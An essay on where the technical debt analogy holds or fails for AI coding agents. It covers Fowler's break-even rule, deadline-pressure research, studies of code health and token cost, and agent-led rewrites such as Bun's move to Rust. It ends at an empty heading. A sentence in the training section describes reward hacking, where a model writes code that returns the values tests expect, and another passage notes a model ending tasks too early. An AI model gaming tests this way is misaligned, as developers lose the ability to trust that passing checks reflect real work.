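# Where the technical debt analogy breaks down for AI coding agents

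## Technical debt, the pressures behind it, and how coding agents work

Technical debt is the extra future work created by a change to software that meets an immediate need but makes later changes harder. For example, a team with a Friday deadline might copy a block of code into a second file instead of writing one shared version and calling it from both places. The feature works, but anyone who later changes that logic has to change it twice, and eventually someone forgets the second copy. Programmers have used the term since the 1990s, mostly to describe one another's work. A growing share of code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for reading, editing, running and testing code. Agents leave similar shortcuts, but how well the term fits them depends on what it meant when applied to people.

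### Cunningham's loan

The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short experience report by the programmer Ward Cunningham on a program for managers of short-term securities. A small team wrote the program in Smalltalk, growing it from a working prototype and rewriting its mature parts many times, which Cunningham called consolidation. He wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it by rewriting the code, and every minute programmers spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest.

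In Cunningham's account, the indebted code works, and the customer may be perfectly happy with it. The programmers suffer, because once a program holds too much unconsolidated code, nobody can master the whole, each programmer keeps to their own part, and the product becomes inflexible. Cunningham also thought the borrowing was sensible. He contrasted it with the waterfall method, where a team works out a program in detail before writing any of it, and compared that to paying in full up front.

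In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham explained that the metaphor was about learning. A team ships a program that reflects a partial understanding of the problem, learns from its use how it should have thought about the problem, and then refactors, changing the structure of the code without changing what it does, until the program looks as if the team had known this all along. If a team only ever adds features, the program ends up containing no understanding, and interest takes up all of the team's effort. Many later writers took the metaphor to mean deliberately writing bad code and promising to tidy it up later. Cunningham rejected that reading: "I'm never in favor of writing code poorly". He said that repayment depends on the first version being clean enough to show what its writer was thinking.

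Common usage is wider than this. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 653 practitioners in six countries. They were shown a definition of debt as postponed work that helps the project in the short term but that the project may have to pay for later with interest. About 78% called it close or very close to their own understanding. Their examples included poor design (22%), missing tests (20%), code that is hard to read or maintain (15%) and stale documentation (9%). The wider sense is the practical one for agents, because a duplicated function makes the same extra work for the next person whether or not anyone was learning when it was written.

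### Principal, interest and when to pay

Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives the two financial terms a usable meaning. The principal is the cost of putting the shortcut right. The interest is the extra cost that each later change bears until somebody does so. In his example a confusing module makes a feature take six days when it would otherwise take four, so the interest is two days per feature. Cleaning up the module would take five days, and that is the principal. The total number of days then depends on how many features are coming:

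| Features still to build | Leave the module alone | Clean it up first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 24 | 21 |

Cleaning up pays from the third feature onwards. In general, let R be the cost of refactoring, s the saving on each later change, and n the number of later changes that touch the code. Refactoring pays when

n × s > R

which here means 2n > 5.

The inputs to this arithmetic are hard to estimate. Fowler holds that nobody can measure programmers' productivity objectively, so R and s are rough guesses, and n is a guess about what customers will want next year. He advises repaying the debt gradually, starting with a couple of extra days on the first feature to bring the interest down to one day. On his figures, this is slower than the full clean-up if four features arrive (23 days against 21). But it protects against bad guesses, because the effort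 goes automatically to the parts of the program that people keep changing.

Interest on a bank loan builds up over time, but technical debt creates extra work only when someone has to deal with the affected code. A terrible module that nobody touches creates none, and Fowler identifies this as a place where the metaphor breaks down. He is also sceptical of taking on debt to go faster. By his account, teams that neglect quality for speed lose that speed within weeks, well before most of them expect to.

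The saving per change should include the lower risk of failure as well as the working hours saved. In *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) count a higher risk of failure as part of the interest on technical debt. They trace the 2022 collapse of Southwest Airlines' crew scheduling, which stranded more than 16,900 flights and cost over $750 million, to such debt. Feature estimates don't include a cost like that before the failure happens.

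### How deadlines produce debt

Ramač and colleagues asked respondents about the causes and effects of technical debt. Deadlines were the most cited cause, with 170 mentions, and late delivery was the most cited effect, with 142. So teams cut corners to meet one deadline, and those shortcuts make them miss the next. These are counts of opinions, and half of the respondents were developers, who seldom set the deadlines they cite as a cause.

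*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies report higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. The pressure usually starts with a mistaken estimate of how long the work will take. People who are short of time then favour whatever relieves the shortage now over longer-term goals, which psychologists call tunnelling. A hurried engineer therefore picks the solution that is quickest to build and gives little thought to how long it will last. Time pressure also helps engineers focus and stops them from polishing things that nobody asked for, which may partly explain the productivity gain.

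In *Racing Against the Clock*, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025) measured how technical debt changed as release dates approached in eight open-source projects with regular releases. They ran an analysis tool, SonarQube, on daily snapshots of each project's code. SonarQube estimates how many minutes it would take to fix every structural flaw it detects, and the researchers tracked how fast that estimate grew between releases, covering 371 releases in total. In half of the projects, debt built up faster as the date approached. The pace dipped and then climbed towards the deadline in 50% of release cycles at GitLab and 56% at Home Assistant, a home automation program. Django's debt tended to grow in the middle of the cycle, and at Jenkins the most common pattern was no change of pace. The researchers found no evidence that the deadlines caused the increases. The deadlines may have put little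 pressure on developers, since a feature that misses a monthly release can often wait for the next. SonarQube also measures only code debt, meaning structure that makes working code harder to build on, so it would miss a hurried decision about architecture.

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School offered an explanation for why developers take shortcuts even when they know better. They may care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers, and their manager can see the date but not the shortcut. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes one of his cases. A team installing software in a new factory was running late and took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but only after the team's role had become less obvious.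 The team met its deadline. Some months later the software failed as expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

Austin modelled this as a game, which Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) described and tested in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*. Two developers report to one manager. With probability p, a developer gets a deadline she cannot meet with good work. She then decides privately whether to do the job properly and report a delay, or to take a shortcut and deliver on time. If she reports a delay while her colleague appears to be on schedule, she incurs a career penalty C. If one of them takes a shortcut, both incur a smaller penalty Q₁ for the harm to the company's reputation, and if both do, the penalty is Q₂, with C > Q₂ > Q₁ > 0.

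Suppose the colleague never takes shortcuts. A developer with an impossible deadline who reports a delay then looks bad only if the colleague's own deadline was feasible, which has probability 1 − p, so she expects to lose (1 − p)C. A shortcut would cost her Q₁. Good work is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p)C ≤ Q₁, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − Q₁/C.

With C = 4 and Q₁ = 2, the threshold is one half. Below it, both developers take a shortcut whenever they face an impossible deadline, and more pressure leads to more debt. Above it, delays are so common that reporting one carries little stigma. Austin concluded that managers should set aggressive deadlines and keep separate, honest estimates for planning.

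That advice doesn't address teams that already take shortcuts. Even above the threshold, a developer who delivers late looks bad if her colleague always delivers on time, so the team has no reason to stop. Basten and colleagues ran the game with students at a German university, using penalties that put the threshold at one half. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between abstract options. They responded to impossible deadlines by doing good work and reporting a delay 25% of the time at p = 0.4 and 79% of the time at p = 0.9. In the second, 124 students did small web-page programming tasks, and that figure rose only from 43% to 60%, with no significant trend across the pairs of students. Contrary to the theory, shortcuts did not vanish at the threshold in either experiment. The students were playing for a few euros, with no careers at stake, so the experiments are better evidence about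 the logic of the incentives than about any real office. The mechanism is still the clearest explanation of why a competent person would knowingly take shortcuts.

### What holds programmers back

Three restraints work against that temptation. First, programmers care about their careers and reputations, and colleagues can usually find out who wrote what, although in Austin's model the same concern encourages shortcuts when nobody can see the code. Second, programmers absorb standards from teachers, colleagues and the wider profession, and many keep to them when no one is checking. Third, programmers often have to work with their own code later, so they may have to deal with the shortcuts they took. Tan and others, as summarised by Edbert and colleagues, followed 312 items of debt in five projects and found that teams resolved them sooner when the same developer was involved from beginning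 to end.

Organisations also add their own rules and practices, or institutional correctives. A refactoring budget reserves a share of time, money or computing for refactoring, so that it doesn't compete with new features every week. According to Anderson and colleagues, most organisations spend less than 20% of their technology budgets on paying down debt. In code review, a second person reads a pull request, the proposed set of changes, before anyone merges it into the shared code. Ownership makes a named person or team answerable for each part of the program. On-call duty requires the people who run a service to answer its alarms, even at night, which gives them a personal reason to keep it working. An error budget sets in advance how much failure a service may have in a given period. Once the service has used it up, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability. A debt register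 lists known shortcuts with some estimate of what each one costs. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 26% of developers used any tool to track debt and 7% of organisations monitored it systematically.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two fit together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

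The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any instruction files that the user or project keeps, a note of the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in the folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. To fix a bug, an agent might search for the function, open the file, edit it, run the tests, read the failure and edit the file again, with each step taking one or more trips round this loop. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of trips for a single user request.

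Codex sends the entire conversation with each request to the model and doesn't rely on a copy stored on the server. The agent "remembers" its earlier work only because the harness sends the transcript again. The transcript can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle at once. When the transcript passes a set length, Codex compacts it, which means replacing it with a shorter stand-in.

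The context window can also produce something that looks a little like deadline pressure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's 2025 models, tended to end tasks too early as it neared the context limit. Engineers changed the harness to clear the context at intervals. They warn that such fixes rely on assumptions about what a model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve.

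A session is one run of an agent. When it ends, the agent keeps only what it or someone else wrote to files. Anthropic describes two ways to carry knowledge between sessions of its agent Claude Code: instruction files that people write, and notes that the agent writes for itself after corrections. The harness loads both at the start of a session, but the model treats them as context and may not follow them. To block an action whatever the model decides, a developer has to build the check into the harness. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature for agents that improve from session to session. It also uses files, which developers can inspect and manage. Cunningham wanted programmers to put what they had learned back into the program, and an agent can keep what it learned only there or in the notes beside it.

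A coding agent relies heavily on tests to determine whether it has succeeded. A test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. An experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues shows that the model, harness and tests can be separated. They put an open model, Qwen3-Coder, into an open harness called gptme and had the agent refactor 24,620 files, twice each under different instructions. They hid the tests from the agent and used them afterwards to check that the programs still behaved as before. Passing tests show that code gives the right answers in the cases somebody thought to check, but not that it will be easy to change. Cunningham's original debt was in code that worked, so code can pass its tests and still carry that kind of debt.

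The model's habits come from training. After learning from a great mass of text and code, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks the score often comes from tests, because a computer can run millions of them without a human judge. If the tests for a task check only that a new feature works, copying a block of code earns the same score as writing a shared version, so training does not favour the shared version. If each task also ends when the feature works, the score never reflects how hard the next change will be. Training can even strengthen reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by writing code that simply returns the values the tests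 expect. After training, an ordinary session does not change the model's internal numbers.

### Six differences

An agent lacks three things that restrain a programmer. It has no career, so it can't lose a promotion by leaving a mess, and it lacks the reason to hide a delay that Austin describes. It has no professional community whose opinion might matter to it, and any standards it follows come from training or instructions. It also has no memory of writing the code, so a session that encounters a tangled module a month later starts from the files, even if the same model wrote them.

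An organisation can also do three things with an agent that it could not do, or could not afford to do, with its staff. First, it can rerun the agent, asking for ten versions of a change and keeping the best, or for a fresh version of a whole module. If reruns are cheap, R in the break-even rule may be far smaller than any human team is used to. Second, it can check every change automatically, with tests, analysis tools or a second model. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) describe one project in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks, and they think it unlikely that humans thoroughly review everything at that volume. Third, a company that trains the model, or has access to its internal numbers, can retrain it, and the change in behaviour then applies to every later session that runs the new version.

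## The case that the analogy holds: agents also pay for badly structured code

Under Fowler's break-even rule, n × s > R, refactoring is worthwhile when the number of later changes (n) times the saving on each (s) exceeds the effort of refactoring (R). The rule doesn't include the motives of whoever took the shortcut. On this view, debt is a property of the code, so an agent that has to find and edit both copies of a duplicated block has extra work to do, just as a programmer would. That work is the interest on the debt. Remedies that reduce it for people, especially refactoring, should also reduce it for agents. Much depends on s, which is how much easier or safer good structure makes each change for an agent.

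In *Agentic Debt*, Neil Kakkar argues that agents also do worse in badly structured code, based on an episode in his second week at Tano. He asked Claude for a simple feature, but when he ran the program, he saw no change where he expected one. The codebase held three nearly identical copies of the same interface code, and the agent had edited one he didn't know about. Kakkar couldn't follow the code himself, so he merged the copies, deleting about 2,000 lines that were only a few weeks old. The agent then built the feature on its first try. He concludes that code simple enough for people to understand is also the easiest for agents to change, and he expects neglected duplicates to mislead later agents into adding more. This is a single case, though, and Kakkar also understood the code better after the merge, so he may have given better instructions.

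The debt analogy also fits the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports experiments in which these files contained an out-of-date line. Agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but they almost always ran an obsolete test command that tested nothing, and they followed an obsolete procedure in about two thirds of runs. The principal is the one-line edit needed to correct the file, and the interest is the work wasted each time an agent acts on the outdated line. A team that checks only whether the bug was fixed would not notice this debt.

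### Limited attention

Untidy code can slow a model down, even though the model can take in thousands of lines in seconds. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that models, like people, have a limited "attention budget". Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. Today's language models relate every token in the context to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. For these reasons, according to Anthropic, models gradually lose precision as the context fills up. Good structure reduces how much code an agent has to load, because folder and file names help it find the right code, as they do for people.

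A model's usable context can be much shorter than its advertised one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of nine models with advertised windows of 128,000 to one million tokens. Their understanding of code became substantially worse beyond 32,000 tokens, and they were weakest at relationships between different units of code. An agent has to work out those relationships when logic is tangled or scattered over several files.

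However, agents rarely load a whole codebase and instead search it for the code they need. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, the programmer Mario Zechner (2026) says he thinks this search is the first thing to fail, because agents find a smaller share of the relevant code as a codebase grows. When an agent misses an existing function, it writes another, which enlarges the codebase and makes later searches less complete. Zechner thinks agents then struggle to clean up the duplication because they can't find all the code involved. He gives no measurements and calls his evidence anecdotal.

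Kakkar doubts that larger context windows would solve the problem, because a model that can see all three copies still has to work out which one is right, or whether they differ deliberately. The experimental evidence is mixed. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models predicted the output of code after reading either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of context. The longer context raised one small model's accuracy from 36.0% to 40.3% and lowered another's from 40.4% to 37.8%. Larger models generally handled the longer context better. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, added random code to agents' prompts and found that the agents searched about as much as before. So limited attention is a good reason to expect bad structure to hinder agents to some extent, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

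### What Code Health measures

Three studies of how badly structured code affects agents use Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates for each source file. Its software looks for code smells, which are patterns that tend to make code hard to maintain, such as very long functions, deeply nested conditions and duplicated logic. The score combines the number and severity of these smells. CodeScene calls files healthy at 9 or above, problematic from 4 up to 9, and unhealthy below 4.

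CodeScene designed the score to reflect how hard code is for people to understand. In a study of 39 commercial codebases, files with low scores took longer to develop and contained more defects. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) note that every study validating the score has authors affiliated with CodeScene, and so does theirs. A score designed around people is still useful here, because it would not predict how agents perform if they had trouble with quite different features of code.

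### Mistakes in unhealthy code

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor Python programs that contestants had written for programming competitions. The 5,000 programs were 60 to 120 lines long, and each passed its tests and had at least one code smell. Half scored 9 or above, and the researchers classed the rest as unhealthy. Five medium-sized open models refactored all 5,000 programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent running the same model, refactored a sample of 1,000. The researchers counted a program as broken if it failed any test afterwards.

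| Model or agent | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| GPT (open model) | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| GLM | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Gemma | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| Granite | 54% | 63% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17% (not significant) |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% | 27% (not significant) |

Claude Code's relative reduction is as large as those of the medium-sized models, but it broke so few programs that the true figure could be anything from a 59% reduction to a 31% increase. The experiment therefore cannot show that code quality has stopped mattering for Claude Code, only that there were few mistakes left to prevent. The gap was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 9 to 15 for the medium-sized models. Claude Code also made cautious changes, often just renaming variables and tidying the layout, and it left the Code Health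 score unchanged in more than 60% of the programs that still passed their tests.

Even for the medium-sized models, the score is a weak guide to any single file. Borg and colleagues used Code Health, length and a measure of the model's uncertainty to predict which refactorings would break. Code Health was the most informative of the three, but the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

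Writing tests also depends on understanding existing code. In *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, write tests for about 25,000 competition programs in Python, Java and C++. They then planted small faults in the programs and counted how many the tests caught. The median share of faults caught rose from about 35% in the least healthy group of programs to 95% in the healthiest for Java, and from about 3% to 12% for C++. The correlations across individual files were modest (0.21 and 0.34), and in Python the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for length. Because the programs solved different problems, and a hard problem can make a program both messier and harder to test, some of the association may come from the difficulty of the problem rather than the structure of the code.

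### The cost of reading it

Badly structured code can also make an agent use more tokens to reach the right answer. Wirdemann and colleagues found that the median file in the least healthy group contained more tokens than the median file in the healthiest group, by 45% in Java and 44% in C++. Low-scoring Python files contained more tokens mainly because they had more lines. These figures cover reading one file once, but an agent may read many files, some repeatedly.

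Gullstrand Heander and colleagues measured the cost of a longer process on real projects. They took 465 pull requests that agents had written, from 246 open-source repositories, and had four agents review each one and a fifth fix the problems they reported. They ran the whole process with three models and registered their hypothesis and analysis before looking at any results. For each model they estimated

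log(tokens) = a + β × health + γ × log(lines changed) + language + repository

where health is the average Code Health of the changed files before the review. The percentage change in tokens for each extra point is 100 × (e^β − 1). With Claude Sonnet 5, β was −0.036, which means 3.5% fewer tokens per point. The reductions were 4.8% for Qwen3.6 and 6.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These figures cover reviewing and fixing together, though reviewing used about 85% of the tokens.

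The typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7. Going from the lower score to the higher one would save an estimated 22% to 35% of tokens, or about 91,000 per pull request for Sonnet 5 and 360,000 for DeepSeek. On less healthy code, the review agents wrote no more comments but took more turns for each one. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had also predicted that three smells, complex functions, complex conditions and duplication, would each make fixing use more tokens. The first two did for all three models, but duplication did for none. The duplication result gives little support to Kakkar's diagnosis, although scoring files individually may miss code copied across several.

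### Structure or size?

The unhealthy files in the review study were also far longer, with a median of 2,146 lines against 128 for the healthy ones. When the researchers controlled for file length, the link between Code Health and tokens disappeared for all three models. They think bad structure increases token use partly by making files longer, since splitting up a tangled module usually produces shorter files. Their agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so a long file could take several extra turns. But some files are long for harmless reasons, such as tables of data, and the researchers couldn't distinguish these from files that are long because of bad structure. A refactoring that raised the Code Health score without shortening any files might not reduce token use.

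An experiment that changes only the structure is better evidence of cause. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in how many problems SonarQube found. For three pairs, agents made a clean repository messier by adding duplication and dead code and merging small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then did each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, without being told which it had.

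The agent did about equally well on the cleaner and messier code, passing 91.3% and 92.1% of the hidden tests respectively. On the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code-quality tool SonarQube, and they chose the repositories and tasks themselves. Still, this is the most direct evidence that bad structure makes more work for agents.

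The effect varied widely around the average. Cleaner code reduced the tokens read on only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to be sensitive to it, and the change ranged from 47% fewer to 44% more. The agent used 10.7% fewer tokens in the cleaner code on tasks that spanned several modules, but 1.8% more on tasks centred on one very complex function or class. Refactoring helped when it made the relevant code easier to find. In one repository, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that each called about ten clearly named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the clean-up had added helpers around a complex piece of logic without simplifying the logic itself, and the agent read 8% more.

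### How much the interest is worth

Token counts exaggerate the cost in money. Providers charge much less for cached input, meaning text that the model has already processed and stored, such as the earlier turns of a session. Yang and colleagues cite price lists that put it at a tenth of the normal price or less, and records of 8,058 agent sessions in which it made up about 96% of the input. Suppose all of the 91,000 extra tokens for Sonnet 5 were input, and nine tenths of them were cached at a tenth of the price. They would cost as much as

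9,100 + 0.1 × 81,900 ≈ 17,300

ordinary input tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million, that is about five cents per pull request. A clean-up that cost $5 would pay for itself only after about a hundred pull requests. Output tokens cost more and would shorten the wait, and a single prevented failure could be worth far more than all of these savings. But neither Trivedi and Schmitt nor Borg and colleagues found that cleaner code significantly reduced failures for Claude Code.

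The interest may also shrink as models improve, but the review study provides little evidence for this. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three models in the study, showed the smallest effect, but it had shown the largest in a pilot with 45 other pull requests. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not test flagship models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and the other experiments used older or smaller models.

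All of this evidence concerns agents as readers of code. The refactoring and test-writing studies used code from programming competitions, and Trivedi and Schmitt had agents make code messy on purpose. Agents wrote the pull requests in the review study, but the typical pull request had contributed only about 4% of the content of the files that CodeScene scored. Showing that agents create technical debt of their own also requires evidence that the code they write in ordinary work makes later changes harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tests this by comparing agents that build on earlier agents' changes with agents that build on developers' code.

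## The case that debt matters less: code can be cleaned up, rerun or replaced cheaply

Badly structured code can slow agents down but still matter less than it used to if agents also make it cheap to fix. In *Stop worrying about technical debt* (July 2026), Charlie Graham writes that debt used to hurt because repaying it was expensive and politically difficult, and almost always lost to something more urgent, such as a sales deadline. Developers found the work tedious and risky, and they got more credit for features that users could see. Agents can now do much of this work in the background. Whenever a new frontier model comes out, Graham has it search his company's code for problems that older models missed. In his view, debt now lasts only until the next model, often a few months away. He expects that within a year AI will be able to rebuild much of today's code from scratch with a cleaner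 design.

Graham's reasoning is close to Cunningham's. Graham built rough first versions of two products, and development teams later rebuilt the parts that had proved useful and removed the rest. He thinks most technical debt is imperfect code around an unproven idea, and that founders lose more by polishing features nobody wants. He relies on his own experience and gives no measurements.

The programmer Simon Willison also relies on repairs being easy, but he would make them straight away. In *AI should help us produce better code*, he argues that shipping worse code with agents is a choice. Many shortcuts survive because the fix is simple but slow. Developers might call the same thing a "team" in the code and a "group" on the screen because renaming it everywhere would take too long. Willison gives such jobs to an agent in the background and reads the pull request it produces. He merges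 a good result, asks for changes to one that is nearly right, and throws away a bad one. He thinks this takes so little effort that teams can have zero tolerance for minor flaws.

### What cheap repairs do to the break-even rule

Refactoring pays when n × s > R, so a team that always chooses the cheaper option loses, on any one shortcut,

min(n × s, R).

In Fowler's example, where s is two days and R is five, a team with four features to build would lose eight days by leaving the module alone and five by cleaning it up. If an agent cut the cleanup to half a day, the team would lose half a day however many features followed. R is the most time a team can lose to a shortcut, and Graham and Willison both claim that agents have lowered it.

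Agents may also reduce s, because they can work through untidy code that would slow a person down. If s falls faster than R, cleaning up is worthwhile less often. For example, if R drops to a tenth of Fowler's figure and s to a fortieth, refactoring needs more than ten later changes to save time overall, up from three. Debt still matters less in this case, but only because it adds little work to each change, and zero tolerance would waste money.

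The volume of code weakens the case that debt matters less. If cleaning up a shortcut takes a tenth of the work but a team leaves ten times as many shortcuts, the total work stays the same. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reports on Bun, an open-source program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In one month in mid-2026, Bun's bot made about 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes) and its founder made 790, while more than 5,000 pull requests were open. Piirainen is a disappointed user of Bun, and commit counts don't show how many shortcuts the code contains.

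R also includes checking. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison (2026) says that new code has become almost free but that good code still costs significantly more. He considers code good if its developers know it works, it solves the right problem, and it leaves room for later changes. Agents help with most of this, but the developer still has to make sure the code meets these criteria.

Graham's plan to wait for the next model has a break-even rule of its own. Let R₀ be the cost of cleaning up today, R₁ the cost with the next model, and k the number of changes that touch the code in the meantime. Waiting pays when

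k × s < R₀ − R₁.

If s is two days, R₀ is five and R₁ is one, waiting is worthwhile only if fewer than two changes are made in the meantime. Waiting therefore makes sense for code that rarely changes. It makes the least sense for the parts of a program that agents change every day, unless s has become very small.

### Discarding, sampling and regenerating

Instead of repairing bad code, a developer can have an agent write it again. The simplest way is to use version control to restore the code from before the session, correct the instructions and start a new session. Anthropic (2026) describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs group, used agents to translate a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. He ran the whole process, revised the rules based on the result, threw the code away and started again, keeping only the third version. Starting again also removes workarounds from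 earlier attempts. When the programmer Christopher Chedeau (vjeux) had Claude translate the battle simulator Pokémon Showdown from JavaScript to Rust, he found that for some functions it was better to delete everything and ask for a fresh translation than to fix the "simplified" versions Claude had written.

A developer can also run several attempts from the same starting point, test them all and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

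1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 0.6 probability of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 94%. But attempts by the same model may not be independent. If the model misreads the instructions in the same way every time on a tenth of tasks, no number of attempts will raise the success rate above 90%. The developer also has to choose the best attempt. When several pass the tests, a person or some measure of structure has to decide which will be easiest to change, because the tests don't measure that. Willison uses the same approach before writing the real code, having agents prototype competing designs and then comparing them.

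Regeneration goes further and treats the code as disposable. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a method in which the specification is the authoritative record instead of the code. The specification sets out what the program must do, how well it must perform, which security rules it may never break, and how its parts fit together. An agent writes code from it, automatic checks reject any version that violates it, and the agent tries again. To change the program, developers change the specification. Anthropic's guide applies a similar rule to translation. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, the engineer adds a sentence to the translation rules and regenerates the affected files instead of patching them by hand.

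When code is regenerated from a specification, a clumsy function lasts only until the next regeneration, but a mistake in the specification reappears every time. R becomes the cost of generating the code, checking it and keeping the specification accurate. Alenezi accepts that simpler projects may never recoup the cost of writing and maintaining a specification.

### Programs that agents have rewritten

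Developers documented several large rewrites by agents in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving the program from the language Zig to Rust. Steve Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how Cloudflare produced vinext, a replacement for the website framework Next.js. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Andreas Kling, 2026) describes moving part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The table compares these projects with Chedeau's simulator.

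| Program | Size | Time | Main check | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | Existing tests, with over a million assertions | 19 known regressions, all since fixed |
| vinext | 94% of Next.js's programming interface | Under a week | About 2,080 tests, some copied from Next.js | Security flaws that the tests missed |
| Ladybird (part) | 25,000 lines of Rust | About two weeks | Identical output from old and new versions, and 65,359 tests | No regressions found |
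| Pokémon Showdown | About 100,000 lines of Rust | Four weeks | 2.4 million simulated battles in both versions | 80 battles came out differently |

Bun is the largest of these. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Sumner was tired of fixing crashes and leaks, many of which Rust's compiler would have prevented. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files and then had agents translate all 1,448 into Rust. One agent wrote each new file, and two others checked it for mistakes. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The new code initially produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Agents worked through those, then the failing tests. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions.

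The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, with little time for anything else, and he says the realistic alternative was never to do it. This fits Graham's argument well, because a repayment that would always have been put off for other work became affordable. The new version also leaks far less memory, using 609 megabytes after 2,000 repeated builds, compared with 6,745 before. But ten attempts at this price would cost $1.65 million, so sampling is more practical for components than for whole programs of this size.

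Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked a value also updated a list. Rust leaves such checks out of released versions, so the update stopped happening and some web pages failed to reload during development. In another case, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit.

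The 11 days also exclude much of the work of getting the new code to users. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Willison (2026) dates the first stable release to include it, Bun 1.4, to 20 August. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list fixes for more than a dozen regressions introduced in 1.4. We can't tell how many of them came from the rewrite, because the release also added many features and, by Bun's count, fixed over 2,900 issues. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and so had a commercial interest in the project's success.

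### Equivalent code can keep the old structure

Bun's rewrite removed the debt that came from the choice of language but kept the program's structure. Sumner asked for Rust that closely mirrored the Zig, so that his team would still recognise it, and put off most of the restructuring. Kling made the same choice at Ladybird, writing that the new code has a strong "translated from C++" feel and that simplifying it would come later. These projects show that agents can translate large programs quickly under close supervision, but they are weaker evidence that agents can restructure them. Krieger's project is closer to what Graham predicts, because he redesigned the program as he moved it.

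*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested whether agents can complete such migrations and also checked the quality of the result. It gave 20 whole-repository tasks to 26 combinations of model and settings, one run each. Only 7 of the 20 tasks had an acceptable result from any combination. In one run, Claude Opus 5 translated a C program into Rust and passed all 4,184 behavioural checks, but it scored zero because the new code reproduced the old program's hand-managed memory almost field by field. A team that relied only on those checks would have counted the migration as a success. Sumner and Kling spent days or weeks steering their agents, so the benchmark is probably a better guide to migrations that nobody steers.

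### What the tests and specification leave out

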